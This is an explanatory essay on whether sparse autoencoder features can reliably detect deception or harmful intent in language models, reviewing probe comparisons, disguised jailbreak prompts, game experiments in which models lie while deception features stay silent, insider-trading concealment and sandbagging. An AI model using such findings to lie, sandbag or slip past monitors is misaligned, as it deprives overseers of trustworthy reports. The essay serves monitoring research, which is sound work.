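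The nonlinear error stayed constant because, as the SAEs grew, their total error shrank but a linear map predicted a smaller share of it. In an invented example, a small SAE has an FVU of 30% and a linear map predicts 60% of its error, so the nonlinear part is 12% of the activations' variance. A larger SAE has an FVU of 20%, but a linear map predicts only 40% of its error, so the nonlinear part is again 12%. The larger SAE has learned some of the features the smaller one missed, but its nonlinear error is the same size.

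Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors that the SAE itself introduces when it reconstructs concepts it does have. A larger dictionary need not reduce these errors if the number of active features per token stays fixed. In artificial data built from SAE reconstructions, noise added to the SAE's output showed up mostly as nonlinear error (correlation 0.90). But the method failed on sums of random directions, where the nonlinear part changed with dictionary size even without added noise. The researchers also tried a slower procedure that searches for better feature values for each activation. It reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause, though imprecise decoder directions could be.

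The finding that nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow is well supported only for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the four other layers examined closely, the error fell somewhat, although those layers had fewer SAEs to compare.

A missing deception feature would most likely be in the linear part of the SAE's error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher for interpretability. So the error of a good SAE contains further features that a language model can describe. Restoring either part to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part matters too.

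### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their errors, which they normalised as in FVU. The curve has a term that shrinks with the dictionary size $n$ and a constant that does not. With 128 active features per token, their fit works out as

$$L(n) \approx 2.14\, n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

| Dictionary size | Shrinking term | Constant | Total error |
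|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.1% | 17.7% | 27.8% |
| 16 million | 5.5% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% |

The last row extends the curve far beyond their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. If the curve holds, a dictionary about 60 times as large would remove only a seventh of the remaining error. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 helps a little, lowering the constant from about 20% to 18%. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

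How much the constant matters for safety depends on its cause. Gao and colleagues suggested that it may come from unstructured noise in the activations. That would be reassuring, since a monitor loses nothing by ignoring noise. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *The Geometric Wall*. They fitted similar curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and found that how quickly the error falls as dictionaries grow depends on the shape of the activations in each layer.

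They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, varying dimension and curvature separately. The error fell more slowly for shapes with more dimensions, and more strongly curved shapes left a larger error at the largest dictionary size. In the few Gemma layers with enough SAE sizes to estimate a constant, the estimates followed the same order. On this account, part of the floor is real structure that a sum of a few straight directions can't match. If deception lies along a curve, though, its features could still fire, and only detail about the curve would be lost. For a claim that deception is inactive, that is a less serious problem than a missing feature.

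The falling part of the curve is also weak evidence that the SAE has learned rare concepts, since the extra features may represent common curved concepts instead, as in the model by Michaud and colleagues. Even an error of zero wouldn't guarantee useful features. As Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely large SAE could store every possible activation as its own feature and reconstruct each one perfectly with one active feature, but we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations.

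*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simpler case, an autoencoder without sparsity. Rotating its features among themselves leaves every reconstruction the same, and a probe that reads all the features works just as well. But a concept that one feature represented before the rotation may need several afterward.

### Two SAEs with a 10% error

The size of the reconstruction error doesn't determine what the error contains. Suppose an activation from a deceptive passage has a squared length of 100 and its deception reading $v \cdot x$ is 3, so deception accounts for 9% of the squared length. Two SAEs each reconstruct this activation with a squared error of 10.

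| Invented numbers | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Error along the deception direction | 3 | 0 |
| Error perpendicular to it | 1 | 3.16 |
| Squared error | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Deception reading of the reconstruction | 0 | 3 |

Both SAEs have a reconstruction error of 10%, but the first loses deception entirely while the second keeps all of it. With the first SAE, an alarm built from a weighted sum of features along this direction could not detect the deception, no matter how many features the developer tracked.

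The reading $v \cdot e$ can't exceed the length of $e$, which is about 3.16 here, so a concept with a total reading of 8 would have to be mostly in the reconstruction. But single concepts are usually much weaker. If 60 equally strong, perpendicular features share the other 90% of the squared length, each accounts for 1.5%, and the remaining 10% could hold six more of the same strength.

Averaging over tokens makes a lost concept even harder to notice, so a developer can report an excellent FVU for an SAE that never reconstructs deception. If deception occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 9% of the squared length there, losing it completely raises the average error by only 0.0009 percentage points. Average prediction loss has the same weakness because it depends mostly on ordinary text.

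### Training a probe on the error

A developer can test this directly by looking for the concept in the error. They run the model on passages labelled deceptive or honest, and save the activation, the reconstruction and the error. They then train a separate linear probe on each of the three and test the probes on held-out passages. If the probe on the full activation works, the other two help to show whether the concept is in the reconstruction, the error or both.

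| Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the error | Likely location of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | In the features, though it may be split or absorbed |
| Fails | Works | In the error, beyond the reach of the features |
| Works | Works | In both, in unknown proportions |
| Fails | Fails | Readable only from the two together |

The third row is easy to misread because a probe can score well on the error even when almost all of the information about deception is in the reconstruction. Suppose an SAE returned 92% of every activation $x$. The error would be $0.08x$, and a probe trained on it would classify passages exactly as well as a probe trained on $x$, because probes can rescale their input. Real errors are also partly linear functions of the activation, so a good score on the error alone is weak evidence that the reconstruction is missing the concept.

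The developer should therefore also measure how much of the signal is in the error. For this, take the direction $v$ from the probe on the full activation and compare average readings:

$$\text{share in the error} = \frac{\text{mean of } v \cdot e \text{ on deceptive passages} - \text{mean on honest ones}}{\text{mean of } v \cdot x \text{ on deceptive passages} - \text{mean on honest ones}}$$

The error contains 8% of the concept's signal for the SAE that returns 92% of everything. In the earlier example, if honest passages have readings of zero, the error contains 100% of the signal for the first SAE and 0% for the second. The rest of the signal is in the reconstruction, because the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error.

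The probe can also fit the labels by chance, because an error vector has thousands of entries and labelled examples of deception are scarce. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do with no real signal. To test whether the model uses the signal, the developer can replace the original activation with the reconstruction alone, then add back only the part of the error along $v$ and see whether the deceptive behaviour returns.

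For common concepts, the features seem to preserve most of the information a probe needs. Neuronpedia lists probe results for the Gemma Scope SAE that leaves 25% of the variance in the activations unexplained, averaged over eight datasets that include professions, product reviews, news and programming code. A probe on all the SAE's features was 96% accurate, compared with 95% for a probe on the full activations. The best single feature reached only 76%. For these concepts, a developer who tracks one feature loses far more accuracy because the concept is spread over several features than because of reconstruction error.

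That result may not carry over to rare or safety-relevant concepts, which are less likely to have features of their own. Probes for harmful intent do lose some accuracy when run on reconstructions instead of activations. If the test shows that much of a concept is in the error, tracking more features from the same SAE won't recover that part. The developer could add an alarm on $v \cdot e$, but running the probe on the whole activation would be simpler.

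## How well does one feature detect harmful intent?

Harmful intent is a good concept for comparing SAE features with a linear probe because developers already monitor for it and have many labelled examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison in March 2025. Their team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a task that matters outside interpretability research.

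They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every entry of an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few features, each representing a real concept, should be less able to learn such patterns.

### Disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

The probes classified whether a user was asking for something harmful. A harmful request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

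The harmful training prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The harder, out-of-distribution test used different collections, including prompts that sound toxic but are harmless. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting the words. The jailbreaks and harmless tasks in the harder test did not occur in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 examples in the harder test.

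The researchers ran the prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read the activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. They generally scored a prompt by the highest value across its tokens. Using only the token that ends the user's message worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the request there.

The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

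A high AUROC can hide a lot of missed cases. Take a feature that never fires on harmless prompts. The harmful prompts on which it fires outrank every harmless one, and the rest tie with them at zero, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{coverage} + \frac{1 - \text{coverage}}{2} = \frac{1 + \text{coverage}}{2}$$

A feature that misses one harmful prompt in five would still score 0.90.

### One feature, twenty features, and a probe

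The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single feature from the original SAEs separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even in the training set that the researchers used to choose the best feature. Unfamiliar jailbreaks therefore don't explain the failure.

Groups of features did much better. The researchers tried groups of 2 to 50, and five features were enough to close most of the gap to the linear probe. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training set and did nearly as well on the validation set. But the groups did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the linear probe did almost as well as before. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the groups would generalize better than the linear probe.

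A developer could assemble a set of features that catches nearly every known kind of harmful request and still miss requests in a new disguise. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to expect this. They varied 1,000 prompts and recorded which features changed in 27 SAEs for eight language models. In every SAE, adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper caused stronger recurring changes than small edits to wording or punctuation. Features selected on some versions of a prompt changed in the same direction on 95% of new versions. If a disguise keeps a feature from firing once, it will probably do so again when the user tries a variation, so ten attempts give the feature far fewer than ten independent chances to fire.

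The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 also needs some caution, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful examples above harmless ones, while a working monitor needs a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports on probes for harmful requests in four model families. A threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer would have to recalibrate such a probe on real traffic before relying on it.

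### Fine-tuning on conversations

Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because the training data contained no model responses. They had trained the SAEs on the chat model's activations over ordinary web text formatted as user prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The best single feature improved a lot and in some cases came close to the probe, even on the out-of-distribution set. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about equally well.

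They also added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, but this made no significant difference. The result is only weak evidence against Goldowsky-Dill's suggestion of collecting activations on examples of harmful behaviour so that an SAE can learn features for it, because the researchers thought their setup might be too noisy to reveal small improvements, and because a user's harmful request differs from a model's own plan for sabotage.

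### What the reconstruction loses

The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations to test whether the SAE had kept the relevant information.

| Loss in probe performance | Training set | Same kind, held out | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After fine-tuning on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

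These losses seem to be in AUROC. If so, the original SAE lowers the out-of-distribution score from 0.999 to about 0.951, which means the probe misranks about 5% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, up from 0.1%. The loss is about 27 times smaller on familiar prompts, so a developer who tested only on those would conclude that the SAE preserves almost all the information the probe uses.

Smith and colleagues take the loss as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. That is plausible, but the reconstruction may still contain the signal along a direction that the probe did not learn from familiar prompts. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations, as would measuring the share of the signal in the error. The distinction matters for a monitor because better-chosen features could recover a signal that is still in the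 reconstruction.

### Why the features fell short

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and guess that a mixture of them is true.

Harmful intent may be a combination of many concepts, such as violence, drugs and secrecy, that the model represents separately. A linear probe can add up many of these. If so, even a perfect SAE would have no feature for harmful intent, and a developer who tracked the nearest one would detect only one of those concepts. Part of the problem could be that "harmful" depends on the judgement of whoever writes the labelling rules. But in that case, as the researchers point out, it is surprising that the linear probe transferred so well.

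The SAE may also have learned the basic concepts badly, for instance through splitting or absorption. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example of a related failure. If the training data contains concept A with B, and B with C, but never A with C, even an SAE trained with the correct labels fails to reconstruct A with C. Sparse coding, which solves for the feature values separately for each activation, succeeds. A new jailbreak around a familiar request is also a new combination, so this failure could explain why groups of features transferred poorly. It can't be the whole explanation, because linear probes also fail on new combinations when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and the DeepMind probe did not fail.

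A third possibility is that the dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions, so the SAE probe has to approximate them with the features it has.

Finally, the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe favor the real ones. Early on, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for telling their two training collections apart seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

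The first three explanations all imply low coverage, but they call for different remedies. Tracking more features can help if harmful intent has many ingredients or if the SAE has split them up, but it won't recover a direction that the dictionary lacks. Accidental patterns instead make the measured coverage misleading. On the uncorrected data, an alarm for the *absence* of question marks would have caught every harmful prompt, but its coverage in deployment would have depended on how people punctuate.

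### A feature that knows only English

Results from one concept and one model don't show how SAEs compare with probes in general. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that ranged from spotting basketball players' names to judging whether one statement follows from another. They also used layer 20 of a Gemma 2 9B model, and their SAE probes could use 16 or 128 features.

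To imitate how a practitioner would choose a classifier, the researchers trained several ordinary kinds on each task, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. An SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no advantage when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, the conditions where the researchers had hoped they would help.

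Their clearest case of poor coverage is a feature for living rooms. It predicted whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and did not fire on the French one at all. Assuming no false alarms, the formula above gives a coverage of 98% in English and 28% in French. Someone who had tested the feature only in English would have had good reason to assume that the phrase was absent whenever the feature did not fire.

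A feature's description can also fail to mention a concept that the feature detects well. The best feature for recognising Italian places scored 0.989, but its automatically written description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so an auditor who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would not have found it.

Good scores can also arise by chance, as they did with the untrained SAE for image models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the best single feature in SAEs with some components frozen at random values predicted a concept nearly as well as the best one in fully trained SAEs.

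Better training has not improved results much so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement on these tasks. The newer SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) did better than older ones on another benchmark but only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

### Where SAE probes have done well

Anthropic had obtained a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. When they used each feature's highest value over the prompt, classifiers trained on features did about as well as those trained on raw activations, or slightly better, on artificial test prompts. On prompts written by people, the feature classifiers did slightly worse. They had their biggest advantage on prompts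 translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where they scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifiers scored 0.90.

These classifiers could draw on the whole dictionary, and the researchers had trained the SAE on extra biology text, which may explain why the result looks like the reverse of the living-room result. A small decision tree over features was easier to understand but less accurate. To the researchers' surprise, a classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as the others. They suspect that the SAE shrinks its features slightly, leaving a faint copy of each one in the error.

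Kantamneni and colleagues think the overall advantage may have come from a weak baseline. Taking the highest value over a prompt makes sense for a feature, but much less for a single entry of an activation, which need not mean anything by itself. In their tests on 60 datasets, SAE probes that used the highest values beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that didn't. When the baseline also included probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the 19.6% dropped to 8.7%.

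A year later, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a more robust success. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes monitors that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team had to train the monitors on artificial messages. On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal data than any of the other probes, including those that learn which tokens to attend to, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how strictly the team counted a match.

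Goodfire suggests several possible reasons its results differ from DeepMind's. The shift from artificial to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests. The task also required labeling single tokens, much of the text was Japanese, and the SAE was small for its model, with eight features per activation dimension instead of the usual 32. Goodfire expects larger SAEs to split features more and to transfer worse when there are few training examples.

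Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, tested whether an SAE is needed to monitor the topic of a reply. As Gemma 3 writes each token, their monitors assign it to one of seven subjects, such as legal, financial or healthcare. The SAE-based monitors read 1,500 features, 150 from each of ten layers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, one type of monitor reached an average F1 of 96.4% with features and 96.3% with raw activations. Another reached 95.5% with features and 97.5% with raw activations. The SAE therefore didn't improve accuracy, but it allowed smaller monitors (2.1 million parameters instead of 20.7 million for the first type) whose inputs a person can inspect.

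Which features the monitor used mattered more than whether it used features or activations. When Mallagundla and Patel picked the 1,500 features by total activity instead of using topic labels, the F1 of the first monitor dropped from 96.4% to 87.4%. On the same set of replies written by Gemma, the version with activity-selected features assigned only 69% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about, while the version with label-selected features assigned 95%. Even for subjects as plain as law and healthcare, a large set of active features can be a poor detector if nobody has used labelled examples to choose them.

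These successes support monitors that combine many features, using weights learned from labelled examples. None of them involves tracking a single feature, and a log showing that one feature stayed at zero is a much weaker tool than such a monitor.

### Discovery or detection?

The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results, but kept SAEs as one tool among others. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team later argued for starting with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when they fail.

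Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the mixed record of SAEs makes sense once we separate detection from discovery. Detection means finding where a concept chosen in advance occurs, while discovery means finding which concepts matter, such as which themes in a headline attract readers. SAEs have mostly performed worse than simple baselines at detection but have done well at discovery.

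Their explanation is that missed cases matter less when a feature is used to suggest an idea than when it is used for detection. Suppose a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, but fires on only half of the headlines about protests. A researcher can still label all the headlines for protests and test the idea without using the feature again. Detection has no such second step, so every case the feature misses is an error in the result.

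An inactivity claim is a form of detection, since anyone making it specifies deception or harmful intent in advance and relies on the feature to find every case. Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for such tasks and note that results are improving. But according to Mallagundla and Patel, Goodfire, which built the Rakuten monitors, now recommends against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance.

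Other researchers think the probing tests were the wrong way to judge SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not help a sparse probe generalise. On this view, the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, which may be false however good the SAE is. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly argued that a task may depend on many basic concepts, in which case a probe limited to a few features would perform worse even with an ideal SAE.

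These objections are reasonable as a defence of SAEs, but they don't support the inactivity claim. If an ideal SAE would spread harmful intent over many features, the claim still fails, though not because of poor training. One of the DeepMind researchers replied similarly to Marks. A small gap would be acceptable, but a large one means that the SAE did not find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE is bad.

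Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where nobody has data that isolates the concept. For example, it may be hard to collect data that separates a model that states its own beliefs from one that states its user's. A person who can read features might tell the two apart without such data. Marks and colleagues had earlier used this approach, without any gender labels, to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from biographies. Simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that a lack of data would often be a problem, because interpretability also takes a lot of work and the same effort could go into creating the data.

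Labelled examples of deception may well be scarce, because it is hard to know when a model is lying. This is probably the best argument for watching a deception feature. But a developer who has too few examples to train a good probe may also have too few to measure how much deception the feature misses.

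## How well do deception features detect lying?

A developer with too few labelled lies can produce more by giving a model a strong reason to lie. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, did this with a version of the party game Secret Hitler, in which players with hidden roles elect a president. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The model reads an invented record of the first five rounds and takes over in the sixth as the secret leader of the Fascists, who win if the other players elect the model president. Two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist.

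All 38 models lied at least once. So did all six models tested on a version that renamed the factions Snails and Slugs. The 2 to 30 runs per model are enough to show that these models can lie in the game, but too few to estimate precisely how often they do. Grok 3, for example, lied in 2 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The prompt also includes an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues make no claim about spontaneous lying. This matters less for testing a detector, because the model's role is in the prompt and anyone can use it to check whether the answer is false.

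### Silent during the lie

The researchers then searched a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features for labels containing words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

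For most of these lies, a developer could have truthfully reported that the "deception and betrayal" feature stayed inactive. An inactive deception feature therefore doesn't guarantee honesty. But DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many lies they examined or how often each feature fired, so we can't calculate coverage. They also don't compare the lies with honest answers, so the secrecy feature may have been responding to the prompt, which is full of words like "secret" and "hidden".

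The team also tried the features on reports from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. Because Gemma was only reading GPT-4's lies, a feature for text about deception might be expected to fire on these reports, but there would be no reason to expect this of a feature for Gemma's own lying.

### Wrong label, partial coverage or just a game?

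The simplest explanation for the feature's failure to activate is that its label is wrong. The labels were generated automatically, and a feature called "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal but not to a model's own lies. Alternatively, the feature may detect some lies but miss those told in games, perhaps because a feature for party games activates instead. Or the model may not represent a bluff in a game as deception, just as poker players don't usually think of bluffing as dishonest.

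An experiment to separate these explanations should vary the role and the answer independently.

| Assigned role | Answers "I am a Snail" | Answers "I am a Slug" |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | Honest | Lie |
| Slug | Lie | Honest |

A detector could separate the two cases in the left column just by recognising the role, so the comparison should include all four cases. If the role is $r$ and the answer is $c$, each $+1$ for Snail and $-1$ for Slug, a detector that computes $\alpha r + \beta c$ gives $\pm(\alpha - \beta)$ on the lies and $\pm(\alpha + \beta)$ on the honest answers. Both sets of scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. To do better, the detector needs information about whether the role and answer match. Some versions of the game would have to reward a Snail for posing as a Slug, so that the model has a reason to tell both kinds of lie.

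The developer would also collect lies the model tells outside the game and train a linear probe on them. Testing both the feature and the probe on all the lies would then help identify the cause.

| Feature on lies outside the game | Probe on lies in the game | Likely reason for the feature's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Works or fails | Wrong label |
| Fires | Works | Partial coverage |
| Fires | Fails | The model may represent a game move differently from other lies |

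The last row is the least certain, because probes often fail on new kinds of lies for other reasons. The developer could check it by retelling the same situation as a job interview in which the candidate hides a conflict of interest. If the feature now fires, the game setting probably explains why it did not fire before. The reason doesn't matter for a claim that the model made no false statements, because the feature missed one either way.

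The experiment should also test what causes the lies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a hypothetical program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce insider trading and another to decide whether to announce that it will confess. The program can print a plan to trade and conceal it, even though no deception produced the words. A test for deception should distinguish this program from a system in which deception helps cause the behaviour. In the game, researchers could remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model still lies.

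A related test has already worked for probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements a model believes to be false. They compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though one had been trained to have it. Their probe, trained on a large and varied collection of other lies, flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones. The transcripts had the same form, so a reader could not have told from the text alone which denials were lies. This shows that activations can contain information about lying that the text lacks, but not that an SAE has a feature for it.

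### Impostors and crewmates

Single features did much better in another hidden-role game. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of the same name, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being voted out. They used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and chose features with labelled examples instead of a keyword search. Each example combined a factual question and a ready-made answer with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The researchers then tested whether the features that differed most between the two instructions could separate impostors from crewmates.

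| Label of the feature | AUROC in the game |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The top two are strong results for features chosen on such different text. If the feature for acts of deception never fired for crewmates, its score would correspond to a coverage of about 70%. If the best feature fires mainly for crewmates, as its label about honesty suggests, its failure to fire would be the warning sign, which is the reverse of an ordinary inactivity claim.

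The bottom feature has an equally plausible label, but its score of 0.182 means that it usually ranks crewmates above impostors, so a developer who chose it by its label would usually get a weaker signal from the deceivers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to analysing deception instead of practising it, and crewmates spend their meetings working out who is lying. Four of the ten listed features scored exactly 0.5, the score of a feature that never fires.

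Even the good scores may not mean that the features detect lying. Each impostor's prompt includes its role, the other impostor's name and advice to speak carefully, so a feature could distinguish impostors from other players by responding to the prompt. Impostors also sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate every turn for lying, so one could compare impostors' lies with their own honest statements. If a feature separated the two, that would be much better evidence that it detects lying.

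### Turning the features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by *steering*, which means changing a feature's strength while the model writes. In the Snails and Slugs version, they adjusted more than 100 features of Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, from −1 (the strongest suppression) to +1. The model lied when the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. As a comparison, suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

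There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising a feature for people being tricked made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise hadn't. The researchers acknowledge that some features may support both lying and playing the game. If so, a setting that broke the model's play may also have switched off part of the lying.

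If several features support a lie, suppressing them one at a time could easily fail. But failed steering doesn't show that a feature is a bad detector. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also steered with their top features, which separated the two roles well, but the impostors either carried on as normal or began to produce nonsense.

Steering with some of the same features did affect truthfulness scores in another setting. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) adjusted groups of two to four features related to deception or role-play, including the one for tactical deception. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and scores were higher with suppression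 in 28 of 29 categories.

So these features can affect whether the model gives true answers. The comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification only made it less truthful. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA can also be an honest mistake. The steering differed too. Berg and colleagues changed several features at once and kept them between −0.6 and +0.6, where the model's output was most stable. Running the Secret Agenda game with the same feature groups and steering strengths would show whether the results differ because of the steering or the kind of falsehood.

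### Secrets and transcoders

The strongest steering effects come from transcoders, which, unlike SAEs, predict a layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it the word must stay hidden, and had a user ask for it. They started from prompt words such as "private" and "hidden", traced which features these words influenced on the way to the answer, and kept those that could change the outcome when steered.

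The search produced a list of 112 "deception features", but only two of the labels contain the word "deception". Most are about secrets, privacy or hiding, which isn't surprising because the search began with words about secrecy. One feature in layer 8 appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

Suppressing two of the ten most common features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made the model reveal the hidden word every time. Suppressing other pairs from the ten revealed the word 46% of the time on average. This is good evidence that a small set of features can control this behaviour. However, the team subtracted five times each feature's original value, which leaves it at minus four times that value, and features don't normally go below zero. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a strong push rather than of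 merely removing the features. Strangely, amplifying all ten also made the model reveal half of the words it had been hiding.

The task is a larger problem, because Lim and colleagues count any answer that withholds the word as deceptive. But a model that replies "I can't share that" is openly keeping a secret without saying anything false. A monitor built on these features would flag a customer-service model that protects someone's password and might miss a lie that involves no secret.

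### Insider trading

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result using many features without relying on labels. They wrote 149 prompts that gave Llama a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether Llama made the trade, found a trade but didn't make it, or refused. In plots of the SAE activations, trades and refusals formed separate clusters, for SAEs from both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

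To find the features responsible, the researchers ranked them by the difference in average activation between trades and refusals. The smaller model's top features were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These are the features one would expect if the SAE were detecting the subject of the response. An order for 500 shares contains a quantity and a transaction whether or not it is legal, while a refusal may contain neither.

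Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it. In the original experiment, GPT-4 deceived its managers after the trade, when it reported to them. A better test would keep the trade the same and compare honest reports with false ones, alongside reports on legal trades. It would also test a classifier on new prompts, because clusters in a plot don't show how many cases a monitor would catch. The new prompts should use different wording, because the 149 prompts recombine the same stock phrases.

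### Is deception one concept?

If a model represents deception in several separate ways, even a perfect feature for one of them would miss the others. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, such as a true statement with a misleading framing. A detector designed only for knowing falsehoods could work perfectly and still miss most omissions and misleading truths.

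Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They had a model process the same factual statements after being told to act as an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe scored above 0.96 AUROC when tested on behaviors such as hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

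Natarajan and colleagues found that the same recipe worked much worse on Gemma 2 9B. It scored 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to guessing, and 0.374 on a test where models contradict known facts under pressure. They then changed the instructions to target 16 types of deception, including white lies, forgery, concealment and bluffing.

| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
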